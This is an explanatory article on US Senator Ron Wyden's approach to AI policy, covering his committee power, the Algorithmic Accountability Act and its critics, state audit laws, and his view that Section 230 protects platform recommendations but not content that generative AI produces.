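# Senator Ron Wyden on algorithmic accountability and AI liability

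## Who Ron Wyden is and what power he has over AI policy

Ron Wyden is a Democratic US senator from Oregon who has worked on internet and privacy law for three decades. He co-wrote Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. His best-known AI proposal is the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would require large companies to study how their automated systems affect people. He has introduced it four times, most recently in 2025, but Congress has not passed it. He also holds that Section 230 does not cover the text or images that generative AI produces. He has also challenged individual automated systems, especially those that government agencies use for surveillance.

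How much of this he can turn into law depends a good deal on his position in the Senate, which is about to improve.

### From legal aid to the Finance Committee

Wyden trained as a lawyer and first represented elderly clients. In the 1970s he helped start the Oregon branch of the Gray Panthers, which campaigned for the rights of older Americans, and he ran a legal aid office for the elderly. He entered the House of Representatives in January 1981 and moved to the Senate in 1996 after winning a special election. His current term runs until January 2029.

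The Senate does most of its detailed work in committees. Each committee's chair comes from the majority party and decides which bills the committee takes up. The most senior member from the other party is called the ranking member. Wyden chaired the Finance Committee for most of 2014 and again from 2021 to 2025. He has been its ranking member since then, with Mike Crapo, an Idaho Republican, as chair. Wyden also sits on the Intelligence Committee, which gives him access to classified information about surveillance.

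Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November 2026, with 54 of the 100 Senate seats, and Wyden is due to return as chair of the Senate Finance Committee in January 2027, according to *Democrats will try to roll back Medicaid cuts, stop tariffs* (2026), a report from Oregon's public broadcaster, OPB. The committee handles taxes, tariffs, Medicare (the federal health insurance for older people) and Medicaid (the program for people on low incomes). These are a large share of what the federal government does, and some of the committee's work affects AI directly, such as how the tax code treats data centers or what happens to workers who lose their jobs to software.

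It does not include general technology law. Bills that regulate AI companies as such usually go to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, which oversees consumer protection and communications and does not include Wyden. So the promotion gives him much new power, but not over the committee that would have to approve his main AI bill. He could still try to attach AI provisions to a tax or health bill, or bargain with the Commerce chair for a hearing. Committee responsibility for AI may also change. In November, Senate Democrats were debating how to set AI rules quickly in the new Congress, and one senator proposed a select committee for the purpose, as the Associated Press reported in *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

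### How bills die, and how one senator can hold them up

A senator can easily introduce a bill, but most bills never leave committee, because the chair has no duty to give them a hearing or a vote. A bill that does leave committee needs time on the Senate floor, which the majority leader controls, and usually 60 votes to end debate. The House must then pass the same text, and the president must sign it or two thirds of each house must override a veto. Any bill left unfinished when a two-year Congress ends lapses, and its sponsor has to reintroduce it. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

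According to *Ron Wyden OR Democratic Senator* on Votewiser, a site that compiles government data, Wyden had introduced 98 bills and resolutions in this Congress by October 27, 2026, and none had become law. That count makes him look less effective than he is, because he was in the minority the whole time, some of the 98 are resolutions that only mark an occasion, and proposals often pass as part of another member's larger bill, which the count doesn't include.

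A majority of 54 will still face the 60-vote threshold. The main way around it is budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass certain tax and spending measures by simple majority. Senate rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, which would almost certainly rule out a requirement that companies examine their algorithms. A tax on data centers could plausibly pass this way, though President Trump could still veto it.

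Blocking a bill is easier, because the Senate runs much of its business by unanimous consent and a single senator who objects can force the leadership to spend days on procedure. A senator who warns the leadership in advance that he will object has placed a "hold" on the bill. Wyden's most famous hold came in 2011, against the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA), the Senate companion to the House's Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA). PIPA targeted foreign websites that dealt in pirated films and music or counterfeit goods. It would have let the government obtain court orders requiring internet providers to stop directing users to such a site, search engines to drop links to it, and payment and advertising companies to stop serving it.

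The Judiciary Committee approved PIPA without dissent in May 2011, and Wyden announced his hold the same day. He supported the aim of fighting piracy but argued that the bill's method would suppress lawful speech and damage the internet's address system. Because of the hold, the majority leader, Harry Reid, had to find 60 votes, and opponents had about eight months to organize. On January 18, 2012, Wikipedia and thousands of other sites went dark in protest, and two days later Reid called off the vote. Wyden had meanwhile backed an alternative, the OPEN Act, which would have left links and addresses alone. It would have sent complaints to a trade agency with power to cut off a pirate site's payments and advertising.

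His support for net neutrality dates from the same era. Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should carry all lawful traffic on equal terms, without blocking or slowing some sites or charging them for faster delivery. In 2006, Wyden introduced one of the first Senate bills to require it and placed a hold on a telecommunications bill because it lacked net neutrality protections. He was still sponsoring net neutrality legislation in 2022. Congress has never enacted a net neutrality law. Federal regulators have adopted and repealed their own rules as administrations changed, and a court struck down the latest ones in January 2025.

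Wyden seems to object to laws that push companies into policing what users say or find, but to be quite willing to regulate how companies treat their users. That would explain why he fought a federal mandate on internet companies in one campaign and demanded one in the other. He started from this position when he turned to algorithms.

A hold may not delay a bill for long when more than 60 senators support it. In September 2026 Wyden introduced a bill to ban new data centers on federal land, after reports that the Trump administration might transfer more than 17,000 acres in six western states for 12 data centers. "Public lands belong to the taxpayers, not corporations," he said in his office's press release, *Wyden Introduces Bill to Ban Data Centers on Public Lands* (2026). He then sought to add the ban to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), a bill to speed up permits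 for energy and other projects. On November 18 he and Oregon's other senator, Jeff Merkley, refused to agree to a timetable for votes on amendments, which stalled the bill that night, as Groetzinger (2026) described in *BAAJA backers admit permitting bill will speed data center construction*. Wyden complained publicly that Republicans were blocking a vote on his amendment. The Senate passed the bill the next day by 62 to 33, with 15 Democrats in favor, including their leader, Chuck Schumer, according to Edwards (2026) in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*. Trump had signed it by early December, as Johnson (2026) noted in *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole*.

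### Letters, hearings and subpoenas

Much of Wyden's work on technology doesn't involve bills. He writes to companies and agencies with detailed questions and publishes their answers or their refusals to answer. In October 2026, he and six other Democrats questioned Meta's use of research tax credits to help pay for its AI data centers, one of many such inquiries in the Senate Finance Committee's *Ranking Member's News*. The committee also announced that in November he and Richard Neal, the senior Democrat on the House's tax committee, opened an investigation into the administration's plan to take a share of Nvidia's sales of AI chips to Chinese companies.

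A company can more safely ignore a letter from a ranking member than one from a chair, who can call hearings and has a realistic route to a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents or testify. The chair also has a larger staff to review responses. This is probably the biggest change that January will bring for Wyden's inquiries, as opposed to his bills, though it applies only to subjects within the Finance Committee's jurisdiction.

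### The FTC and preemption

Wyden would put the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, in charge of the Algorithmic Accountability Act. The FTC already has broad power to act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, including those that involve software. But it mostly acts case by case after the harm, and it generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of this broad ban. It can seek fines when a company breaks a specific rule. A law that tells the FTC to write rules for automated systems would therefore add duties that companies must meet in advance, with penalties for missing them.

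The second is preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. Congress can set a minimum and let states go further, or it can make the federal rule the only one. Companies tend to want a single national standard, since complying with dozens of different state laws is expensive. Critics usually object that Congress may override working state laws and put little in their place. Trump's 2025 tax and spending bill included a provision that pressed states to suspend enforcement of their AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it that July, with Wyden in the majority.

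The idea came back within a year. A House draft from Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Some legislators would now accept preemption in exchange for federal rules. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that paired preemption with stricter federal control, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Under that draft, AI companies would owe a duty of care and the government could block unsafe models.

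### What worries him about AI

When Wyden introduced his first algorithm bill in 2019, he spoke of computers helping to decide who could buy a home, get a job or go to jail, and of biased data making discrimination worse. His concerns have widened since, but they are still about identifiable people and the companies or agencies responsible. In November 2026 he demanded that Meta, Google and Apple explain why they had failed to enforce their own bans on apps that produce fake nude images of real people. He raises civil liberties mostly in his surveillance work, where he objects to agencies buying personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get.

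Wyden has more recently taken up the threat AI poses to jobs. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) announced two draft bills on October 23. "Americans feel the looming fear of AI job losses," he said in it. One bill would set minimum standards for unemployment benefits, extend them in downturns, and create an allowance for job seekers the current system misses, such as gig workers. It would also pay "transition wages" to people who retrain after AI displaces them. The other bill would tax data centers.

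The proposed tax shows how the Finance Committee can use its powers to affect AI without regulating models. Wyden's Democratic staff on the Senate Finance Committee set out the design in August in *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026). New data centers would lose several tax breaks, including the immediate write-off of equipment costs. Operators would also pay a low single-digit percentage of their gross receipts. A company that runs its own AI service on its own machines doesn't bill itself for using them, so for the largest firms the proposal would calculate a minimum figure from a center's costs plus a profit margin, and tax that amount whenever it exceeded actual receipts. Wyden says his priority for the money is direct help for people hurt by AI's economic effects.

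The staff insisted that the tax would not end data center construction or the US lead in AI. This is believable because the biggest companies were on course to spend roughly $700 billion on data centers in 2026, but the staff published no estimate of the tax's revenue or its effect on construction. Republicans and industry groups warn that slowing construction would help China. By contrast, Mitch Jones of the advocacy group Food & Water Action said in NOTUS's *Democrats' Split on AI Grows as a New Plan Emerges* that new taxes alone were "completely inadequate" to address the environmental and energy problems. NOTUS contrasted Wyden's plan with that of Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who want to halt data center construction until safeguards exist and have echoed experts' warnings that AI threatens humanity.

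Congress began seriously addressing those warnings in September 2026. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and to create a federal agency for advanced AI (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Meanwhile, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill, which Semafor's sources considered the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Searches found no statement by Wyden on catastrophic AI risk or superintelligence, and no endorsement of either bill.

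Wyden also did not put AI first when he described his plans for the new Congress. He told Oregon reporters on November 9 that his agenda would be "affordability for us and accountability for Republicans and special interests." The two top priorities OPB reported were reversing Medicaid cuts and extending health insurance subsidies. The October drafts on jobs and data centers, which predate the election, are the closest he has to an AI program for the committee he is about to lead.

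## The Algorithmic Accountability Act: how it would work and what critics say

The Algorithmic Accountability Act would make large companies study the software behind their important decisions about people, try to fix the harm they find, and report to the FTC. It would not ban any type of system or set a limit on how biased one may be. Wyden introduced the current version, S. 2164, on June 25, 2025, with seven Democratic cosponsors (U.S. Senate, *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025*). Representative Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat who has led the House version since 2019, introduced H.R. 5511 that September.

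### Which decisions and which companies

The bill defines an "automated decision system" broadly, as any software or process that computes a result used as a basis for a decision or judgment. This includes a points formula in a spreadsheet as well as a machine learning model. The definition of a "critical decision" narrows the bill's scope considerably. It covers only decisions that have a legal, material or similarly significant effect on a person's access to education, employment, essential utilities, family planning, financial services, health care, housing or legal services, or on the cost or terms of these. The FTC could add comparable items to the list. When a company uses an automated decision system to make a critical decision, the bill calls the whole procedure an "augmented critical decision process", including the work of any staff who act on the software's output.

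The list omits criminal justice, although Wyden spoke of people going to jail when he launched the first version. The bill covers only companies under the FTC's authority, so courts and police departments would have no duties. Banks are also outside that authority, so a bank would not have to assess its lending software, even if a mortgage company making the same loans would.

A company that uses such a process is a "covered entity" if it averages more than $50 million in annual receipts over three years, has more than $250 million in equity value, or uses identifying information on more than a million people, households or devices for its automated decisions. A supplier needs only $5 million in receipts or $25 million in equity value to be covered, provided it expects one of the larger companies to use its software for critical decisions.

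Suppose a property manager with $60 million in receipts buys tenant scores from a vendor and turns away applicants who score badly. The bill would cover the manager because of its receipts. The vendor, with $8 million in receipts and data on 400,000 people, falls below the main test's thresholds, but the bill would cover it as a supplier because it sells to the manager. The bill would not cover a landlord with $3 million in receipts and 2,000 tenants who buys the same scores. That landlord's applicants would benefit a little because the vendor would still have to test the scores, but nobody would have to examine how the landlord uses them.

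### What a company would have to test and fix

Before using the scores, the property manager would have to describe how its staff had been choosing tenants, any known harm from that method, and what it hoped to gain from the change. It would consult employees and outsiders such as tenant groups, and record which of their recommendations it rejected and why. It would also have to define success, perhaps as the share of tenants who pay on time, and later compare how the scores performed in use with how they performed in tests.

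The bias test measures differences in performance by race, color, sex, gender, age, disability, religion, family status, socioeconomic status and veteran status, and by combinations of these. Landlords seldom know an applicant's race, but the bill allows companies to estimate these traits from proxies such as ZIP codes if they explain their method. The manager would also examine privacy risks and where the data came from. It would have to evaluate whether applicants get notice, an explanation, a way to appeal and a way to opt out, but it would not have to offer any of these.

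If the manager finds that the scores reject Black applicants far more often than white applicants with similar incomes and rental histories, it must "attempt to eliminate or mitigate" the harm in a timely manner. It could press the vendor to drop a misleading input, or stop using the scores. It could also leave the problem alone if it documented a compelling, non-discriminatory interest and explained why nothing else would serve that interest. This is softer than what Wyden first promised. In his office's press release, *Wyden, Booker, Clarke Introduce Bill Requiring Companies To Target Bias* (2019), he said companies would have to "fix any discrimination or bias they find."

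### Who would see the results, and when

The manager would send the FTC a summary report before it started using the scores and another every year. These reports would include the test results, any differences between groups, the harms the manager found and what it did about them. The manager would keep the full assessment itself and would have to hold on to it for three years after it stopped using the system.

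The public would get much less information. The FTC would run a searchable online repository showing which company uses a system, what decision it is used for, where its data comes from, and how to appeal. The repository would list the types of measures the company uses to judge performance, but the bill does not require it to include the results. A rejected rental applicant could learn that the property manager uses tenant scores, but probably not whether the scores treat people like them worse.

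The FTC would set up a Bureau of Technology with at least 50 staff and could hire 25 more people for enforcement. Violating the act would count as violating an FTC trade rule, so the agency could seek fines even for a first offense. State attorneys general could also sue on behalf of their residents.

The FTC would have two years to write the rules, and companies would then have two more before they had to comply. If the bill became law in mid-2027, the property manager might have no obligations under it until mid-2031, and the repository might not open until the end of that year. By then the manager would very likely have replaced the scoring system it uses today.

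### Four versions and no committee vote

The 2019 bill, which Wyden wrote with Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey and Clarke, applied to "high-risk" systems. These included systems that might produce biased decisions, systems that used sensitive data such as race or gender identity, and systems that monitored large public places. Companies would have had to assess these systems and address the problems they found, but they would not have had to send the FTC routine reports. When he introduced the bill, Wyden (2019) told the Senate that it was "in no way intended to hinder the adoption" of such technology.

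The sponsors rewrote the bill after talking to dozens of experts and advocacy groups, according to Clarke's press release, *Clarke, Wyden and Booker Introduce Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (2022). The new version replaced "high-risk" systems with the list of critical decisions. It also extended the bill to smaller suppliers and added the summary reports, the repository and the 75 new staff.

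The U.S. Senate's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* (2023) and the 2025 bill both follow the 2022 wording apart from small edits. Wyden's office announced in *Wyden, Booker and Clarke Introduce Bill to Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the bill covered generative AI used for critical decisions. That didn't require new language, since an employer who has a chatbot rank job applicants is already using software as a basis for a decision. The core text is older than ChatGPT, but it has aged fairly well because it regulates the decision and hardly mentions the technology.

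The 2025 House bill instead regulates "covered algorithms", a term that includes software for ranking information or creating products, according to Congress Docket's bill summary *To direct the Federal Trade Commission to require impact assessments*. If both chambers ever passed their versions, they would have to agree on which definition to use.

No version has left committee. *US SB1108* (2019), a page on the legislation tracker LegiScan, lists the first Senate bill as having died in committee, and LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (2022) shows that the second did not advance after its referral to the Commerce Committee. The 2023 bill also lapsed there. The current bill had not moved since its referral when LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) recorded its status in September 2026, and it will lapse in January unless Congress acts.

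Republican opposition only partly explains why the bill has not come to a vote. No Republican has sponsored any version, but Democrats controlled the Senate and its Commerce Committee in 2022 and 2023 and did not bring it to a vote. The bill had eleven cosponsors besides Wyden in 2023 and has seven now. It has a better chance of a hearing under the new Democratic majority, though its record under the last one is not encouraging.

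### The objection that it asks too much

Joshua New made the fullest case against the 2019 version in *How to Fix the Algorithmic Accountability Act*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favors light regulation of AI. His main complaint was that the bill held algorithms to a higher standard than people. He argued that the law should treat a decision that can seriously harm someone the same way whether a person or a machine makes it, and that a law aimed only at machines would discourage companies from using tools that might be fairer than their staff.

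The bill's current text partly addresses this criticism. A company must examine the process that its software replaces, including that process's known failures, so an assessment could show that the software is an improvement. But a company that leaves its decisions entirely to staff still doesn't have to assess them. Wyden's side can reply that existing law forbids people to discriminate, and that software makes discrimination harder to see. Booker made this argument in 2019, recalling that agents had steered his parents away from certain neighborhoods in 1969. His parents found out and fought it, but a family today might never learn that an algorithm had kept a listing from them. This is a good reason to require testing of software specifically, although it doesn't show that human decisions need less scrutiny than they now get.

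New also objected that the bill exempted most companies, even though a small company can do just as much harm to a given person. The later versions partly address this by covering suppliers above $5 million and letting smaller companies submit reports voluntarily. The small landlord in the example is still exempt. The argument for exempting such landlords is cost, since one with 2,000 tenants can't run a serious statistical study of its own but the vendor can.

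His third point has held up better. Developers update software constantly, and New saw no guidance on when an update would require a new assessment. The 2025 bill calls for "ongoing" study and directs the FTC to help companies decide which systems to assess first, but it does not define when a changed system becomes a new one that needs a report before launch. Once the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's 2024 AI Act apply, a supplier will need a new conformity assessment (a check that the system meets the law's standards) after a "substantial modification", as *Fairness Drift* (2026) notes. The FTC could adopt a similar rule by regulation.

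New thought Congress should study the issue further. Failing that, he wanted assessments to be voluntary, with some protection from liability for companies that did them well and time to fix problems before the FTC acted. The sponsors adopted his suggestion that the FTC publish guidance, or came up with the same idea themselves, but they kept the assessments mandatory.

### The objection that it asks too little

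Other critics worry that companies would be assessing their own systems. Arisha Hatch of the civil rights group Color of Change, a supporter of the bill, hinted at this in 2022 when she called companies' own audits "a first step". The bill lists independent auditing as one way to consult outsiders, but a company could choose another.

Many of the bill's requirements are also qualified. Companies must carry out the tests "to the extent possible", and they may skip a requirement that proves infeasible if they record why. The bias test applies to traits "for which the covered entity has information". The property manager might avoid the most important test by saying that it doesn't know its applicants' race and considers estimates from ZIP codes too unreliable. It would have to report this to the FTC, which could then challenge the omission. Whether the FTC did so would depend on its leadership,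 and the president chooses its chair.

New thought the bill too strict in most respects, but also criticized it for letting companies keep their full assessments secret. New wanted companies to publish them with trade secrets removed, so that groups like Consumer Reports could turn them into advice. Wyden's bill expressly does not require this. The FTC could probably still demand a full assessment in an investigation, because the bill leaves the agency's other powers intact.

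The bill also does not let individuals sue over a violation. The rejected applicant could complain to the FTC or a state attorney general, or sue under existing housing law, but could not sue the manager for failing to do an assessment. A rival proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025), includes a right to sue and addresses discrimination by algorithms directly. Private suits would make the law less dependent on the FTC's priorities, but they would also add to companies' costs and make Republican votes even harder to win.

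Many of the groups that want stronger rules support Wyden's bill anyway. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) has backed it since 2019 and endorsed the latest version. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America said in a release from Representative Yvette Clarke's office (2025) that it would help shift "the vast information imbalance" between individuals and the companies using AI. The bill would do little for a particular applicant, but reducing that imbalance seems the best argument for it, because regulators can't write good rules for systems they know nothing about.

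In *US Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 vs. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Mökander, Juneja and colleagues (2022) called the American bill "pragmatic" on the whole but saw room for improvement, and argued that US and EU lawmakers could learn from each other's approach. The EU law is broader because it covers public authorities and has no general exemption for small companies. Wyden's bill lets companies assess their own systems, and the EU law also lets suppliers check most high-risk systems themselves.

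### What happened in New York City and Colorado

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, is the closest the United States has come to testing these ideas. Employers may use an automated tool to hire or promote people only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Fines start at $500, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026). The law is stricter than Wyden's bill in requiring an outside auditor and published results, but it is much narrower, covering only employment and only bias by race, ethnicity and sex.

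Few employers have published audits or notices under New York City's law. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had students check 391 employers and found audits from 18 and notices from 13. They could not tell how many of the rest were breaking the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether their tools fall under it. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, so an employer can say that its recruiters make the real decisions. Wyden's definition would be harder to avoid because it covers software whose result serves as a basis for the decision.

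The audits that do exist may miss bias. Auditors compare groups using an impact ratio, which is one group's success rate divided by that of the most successful group. For tools that score candidates, success means scoring above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues showed in *Local Law 144* (2023) that this measure can't reliably detect bias because it ignores how scores are spread above and below the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the 20 highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those 20, it will interview no women.

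Combining results for different jobs can also hide bias. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) found significant disparities for individual positions that disappeared in the overall figures, and recommended that auditors measure each position separately. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York City never specified whether an audit should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process. Wyden's bill does better on this point because it requires companies to assess both. However, it lets companies and the FTC choose the metrics, and New York's experience suggests that a poor choice could undo much of the law's value.

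Colorado came closer to Wyden's approach and then abandoned it. A 2024 state law required impact assessments and risk management for AI used in important decisions. Legislators postponed its start to June 2026, and in May 2026 the governor signed a replacement that takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *Fairness Drift*, the new law drops both requirements and relies on notice, explanations of unfavorable decisions and human review. Colorado thus gave up impact assessments, the core of Wyden's bill, but kept protections that the bill would only have companies evaluate. This is better evidence about the politics of impact assessments than about whether they work, but it is a bad sign for the bill that a state under Democratic control couldn't keep them.

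### State laws and the fight over preemption

Wyden's bill would leave both of these laws in force because its final clause says the bill does not preempt any state, tribal, city or local law. A company could therefore have to submit a report to the FTC and undergo a separate audit in New York.

Wyden introduced the 2025 bill while Congress was fighting over whether to block state AI laws. In May 2025 the House had passed a tax and spending bill that barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senate Republicans changed the ban into a condition on federal broadband money, partly to fit the rules of budget reconciliation. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a shorter version with its chief sponsor, Ted Cruz, but then turned against it and moved to strike the provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on July 1, six days after Wyden introduced his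 bill. Senators agreed less than that count suggests, since many Republicans who voted to remove the provision still wanted a national standard.

House Republican leaders tried and failed to add preemption to the annual defense bill later that year. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funds. His executive order singled out Colorado's 2024 law for criticism. An executive order can't override state law by itself, so the administration still needed Congress, where by 2026 lawmakers had begun to propose federal safety rules in exchange for limits on the states.

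Wyden's bill doesn't fit easily into such a bargain because it would give companies new federal duties without the single national standard they want. He could probably attract more support by dropping the final clause, but he would then be asking states to give up existing laws for rules that might not bind anyone for four years.

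## Section 230: why he would protect recommendations but not generative AI

The Algorithmic Accountability Act would make companies look for harm before it happens, while Section 230 matters when an injured person wants to sue. Wyden has defended Section 230 for thirty years against members of both parties who want to cut it back. He thinks it protects a platform that recommends a user's post, but not a company whose chatbot produces the offending content itself.

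### The law he wrote with Chris Cox

Two court rulings in the 1990s gave online services a reason not to moderate. In 1991 a federal court in New York found that CompuServe, which did not screen its forums, was no more liable for a libelous post than a bookshop would be for a libelous book it hadn't read. Prodigy did screen its message boards, to keep them fit for families. After an anonymous user posted on one of the boards that a brokerage firm had committed fraud, a New York state court ruled in 1995 that the screening made Prodigy a publisher, as responsible for the post as a newspaper is for a letter it prints.

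Wyden and Chris Cox, a California Republican who served with him in the House, wrote Section 230 to reverse the Prodigy ruling. Its key sentence provides that no online service or user "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider." A second provision protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. The victim of a libelous post can still sue whoever wrote it, and the law does not affect federal criminal law.

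An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the content. The AI question depends on the words "in part", which mean that two parties can be responsible for the same content. A service that helped create it is still responsible even if a user helped too.

However, courts have not treated every contribution to content as enough to remove protection. In a 2008 case about Roommates.com, a roommate-finding site, the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court asked whether the site had contributed materially to what made the content unlawful. The site lost protection for menus that made users answer allegedly discriminatory questions, but kept it for a blank box where they could write what they liked.

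### Recommendations and *Gonzalez v. Google*

Islamic State gunmen killed Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student, in Paris in 2015. Her family sued Google, arguing that Section 230 did not protect YouTube when its algorithms recommended the group's videos. When the case reached the Supreme Court, Wyden and Cox filed a brief supporting Google. They argued that the law covers recommendations aimed at particular users as fully as any other way of displaying people's posts, according to Senator Ron Wyden's office (2023). They pointed out that internet companies were already recommending content in 1996 and that algorithms also help to remove undesirable posts.

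The court never answered the question. In a companion case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, it ruled unanimously in May 2023 that the platforms' conduct did not amount to aiding terrorism. It then sent *Gonzalez*, which made much the same claims, back to the lower court without interpreting Section 230. Wyden and Cox wrote in *The authors of Section 230* (2023) that Google and Twitter "do not have Section 230 to thank" for the outcome.

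Most appeals courts have agreed with the brief. The Second and Ninth Circuits ruled in 2019 that Section 230 protects recommendations, according to *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a guide by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The Fourth Circuit and a New York state appeals court did the same in 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to review the Fourth Circuit's decision. But the law firm Quinn Emanuel describes the courts as divided because of *Anderson v. TikTok*, a 2024 case about a girl who died after TikTok showed her a video of a "blackout challenge". The Third Circuit held that the feed TikTok assembled for her was TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 does not protect. It relied on a Supreme Court decision, issued weeks earlier, that treated platforms' choices about what to show as expression under the First Amendment.

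*Anderson* is awkward for Wyden because he and Cox also say that platforms get their right to moderate from the First Amendment. If choosing posts is the platform's own speech, it seems the platform should be liable for it. The best reply is that choosing posts is part of publishing, and Section 230 bars courts from treating a service as the publisher of someone else's words. Prodigy also chose which posts to leave up, and if that had made the posts its own, Section 230 would not have reversed the ruling against Prodigy that prompted the law.

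### Why he thinks a chatbot is different

At the *Gonzalez* hearing in February 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch remarked that AI that generates poetry or polemics does more than select content, so Section 230 doesn't protect it. The technology policy scholar Matt Perault reached the same conclusion that week in *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT* (2023). Wyden and Cox voiced similar doubts that May in a podcast, Jurecic, Perault and colleagues' *Cox and Wyden on Section 230 and Generative AI* (2023). In June, Wyden said at an event that the law shouldn't protect AI-generated content, according to New America's *Wyden* (2023). By September, he and Cox were writing that applications like ChatGPT, "by definition, create content."

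Suppose a newspaper's website falsely reports that a client sued an accountant over a bill, and a search engine copies the false sentence into its results. The accountant can sue the newspaper but not the search engine, which only displayed what the newspaper wrote. Courts have applied this protection very broadly. In 2016 the Sixth Circuit protected Google even though its automatic excerpt had run together text from two neighboring court cases, making a man appear to be involved in a case about indecency with a child.

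Now suppose the search engine puts an AI summary above its results, and the summary adds that a court convicted the accountant of fraud. The newspaper didn't write that and the reader didn't ask for it. If Section 230 protected the search company, the accountant would have nobody to sue. Wyden's position looks strongest here. The Regional Court of Munich reached a similar result under German law in 2026. It found that Google's AI Overviews had confused two publishers with disreputable companies, and it treated the false statements as Google's own content, Techdirt reported.

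In a third case, a coworker uploads the accountant's photograph to an image generator and asks for a nude. The coworker supplied the photograph and the idea and is plainly to blame. But the company's model made the picture, and Section 230 allows for more than one responsible party. On Wyden's reading, the accountant could sue both the coworker and the company.

Both positions therefore follow from the rule that a company is liable for content it creates but not for content it passes on. The rule is harder to apply when an AI summary accurately repeats a false accusation from a news article. The AI company produced the wording, so Wyden's "by definition" seems to leave it unprotected. But the falsehood came from the newspaper, so the company might keep its protection under the *Roommates* test. Wyden and Cox don't address this case in their article, although AI search must produce many such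 summaries.

### The case for protecting AI companies

Jess Miers, then a lawyer at the tech trade group Chamber of Progress, made the fullest argument against Wyden's reading in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023). She argued that ChatGPT produces nothing until a user prompts it, so the user is the information content provider and the chatbot resembles the blank text box on Roommates.com. She also argued that its answers consist of information that other people put on the web. Courts had already protected search excerpts and autocomplete suggestions, which algorithms also assemble from other people's material. She accepted that a company would lose protection if it programmed its chatbot to give unlawful answers.

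Her practical argument was that independent developers could not survive the lawsuits. Because users can type anything, a malicious one could coax out an unlawful answer in order to sue over it. Companies might respond by abandoning their safeguards. *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated*, from the free-market R Street Institute, argues that if a user asks for a harmful lie about the actor Tony Danza, the AI company would be liable too, even though the user set out to create the libel. R Street also warned that the United States would lose ground to China.

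The legal part of this argument has become less convincing. An image generator may produce a nude because the user's prompt asked for one, but a prompt can't explain a fraud conviction that the user never mentioned. It's also hard to call an invented claim third-party information when no third party made it. Miers, now a law professor at the University of Akron, has changed her mind. She told Brown (2026), in *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, that AI providers are "at least partial 'creators'" of what their systems produce and so fall outside Section 230. She favors a new immunity designed for generative AI, and finds it hard to justify liability when a user deliberately gets around reasonable safeguards.

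The worry about cost deserves more weight. Someone who asks for a lie and gets one hasn't been deceived, so the Danza suit would probably fail under ordinary libel law, but a startup would have to pay lawyers to show that. Mike Masnick, Techdirt's founder, argued in Above the Law's *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill* that Section 230 is valuable mainly because it ends weak cases early. That benefit is shrinking because the Ninth Circuit held in August 2026 that the law is a defense to liability and not immunity from being sued, which Techdirt considered a severe blow.

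Perault, who agrees with Wyden about what the law means, suggested a narrow two-year immunity while researchers studied the effects. The advocacy group Public Knowledge rejects any such shield. Its *Sorry Sydney* argues that a shield would leave the rest of society to pay for the harm while tech companies kept the profits. That objection is persuasive for large firms, which can insure themselves or test their products more carefully. But neither it nor Wyden's public statements on AI and Section 230 offer much to a small developer facing a weak claim.

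### Grok

The image example became real in January 2026, when users of Elon Musk's social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. On January 2, a South Carolina woman posted a picture of herself fully clothed. *Breaking down a class action lawsuit filed over Grok undressing controversy* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the next day she found Grok had publicly posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini. Other users obtained sexualized images of children. Musk put the responsibility on users, saying that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

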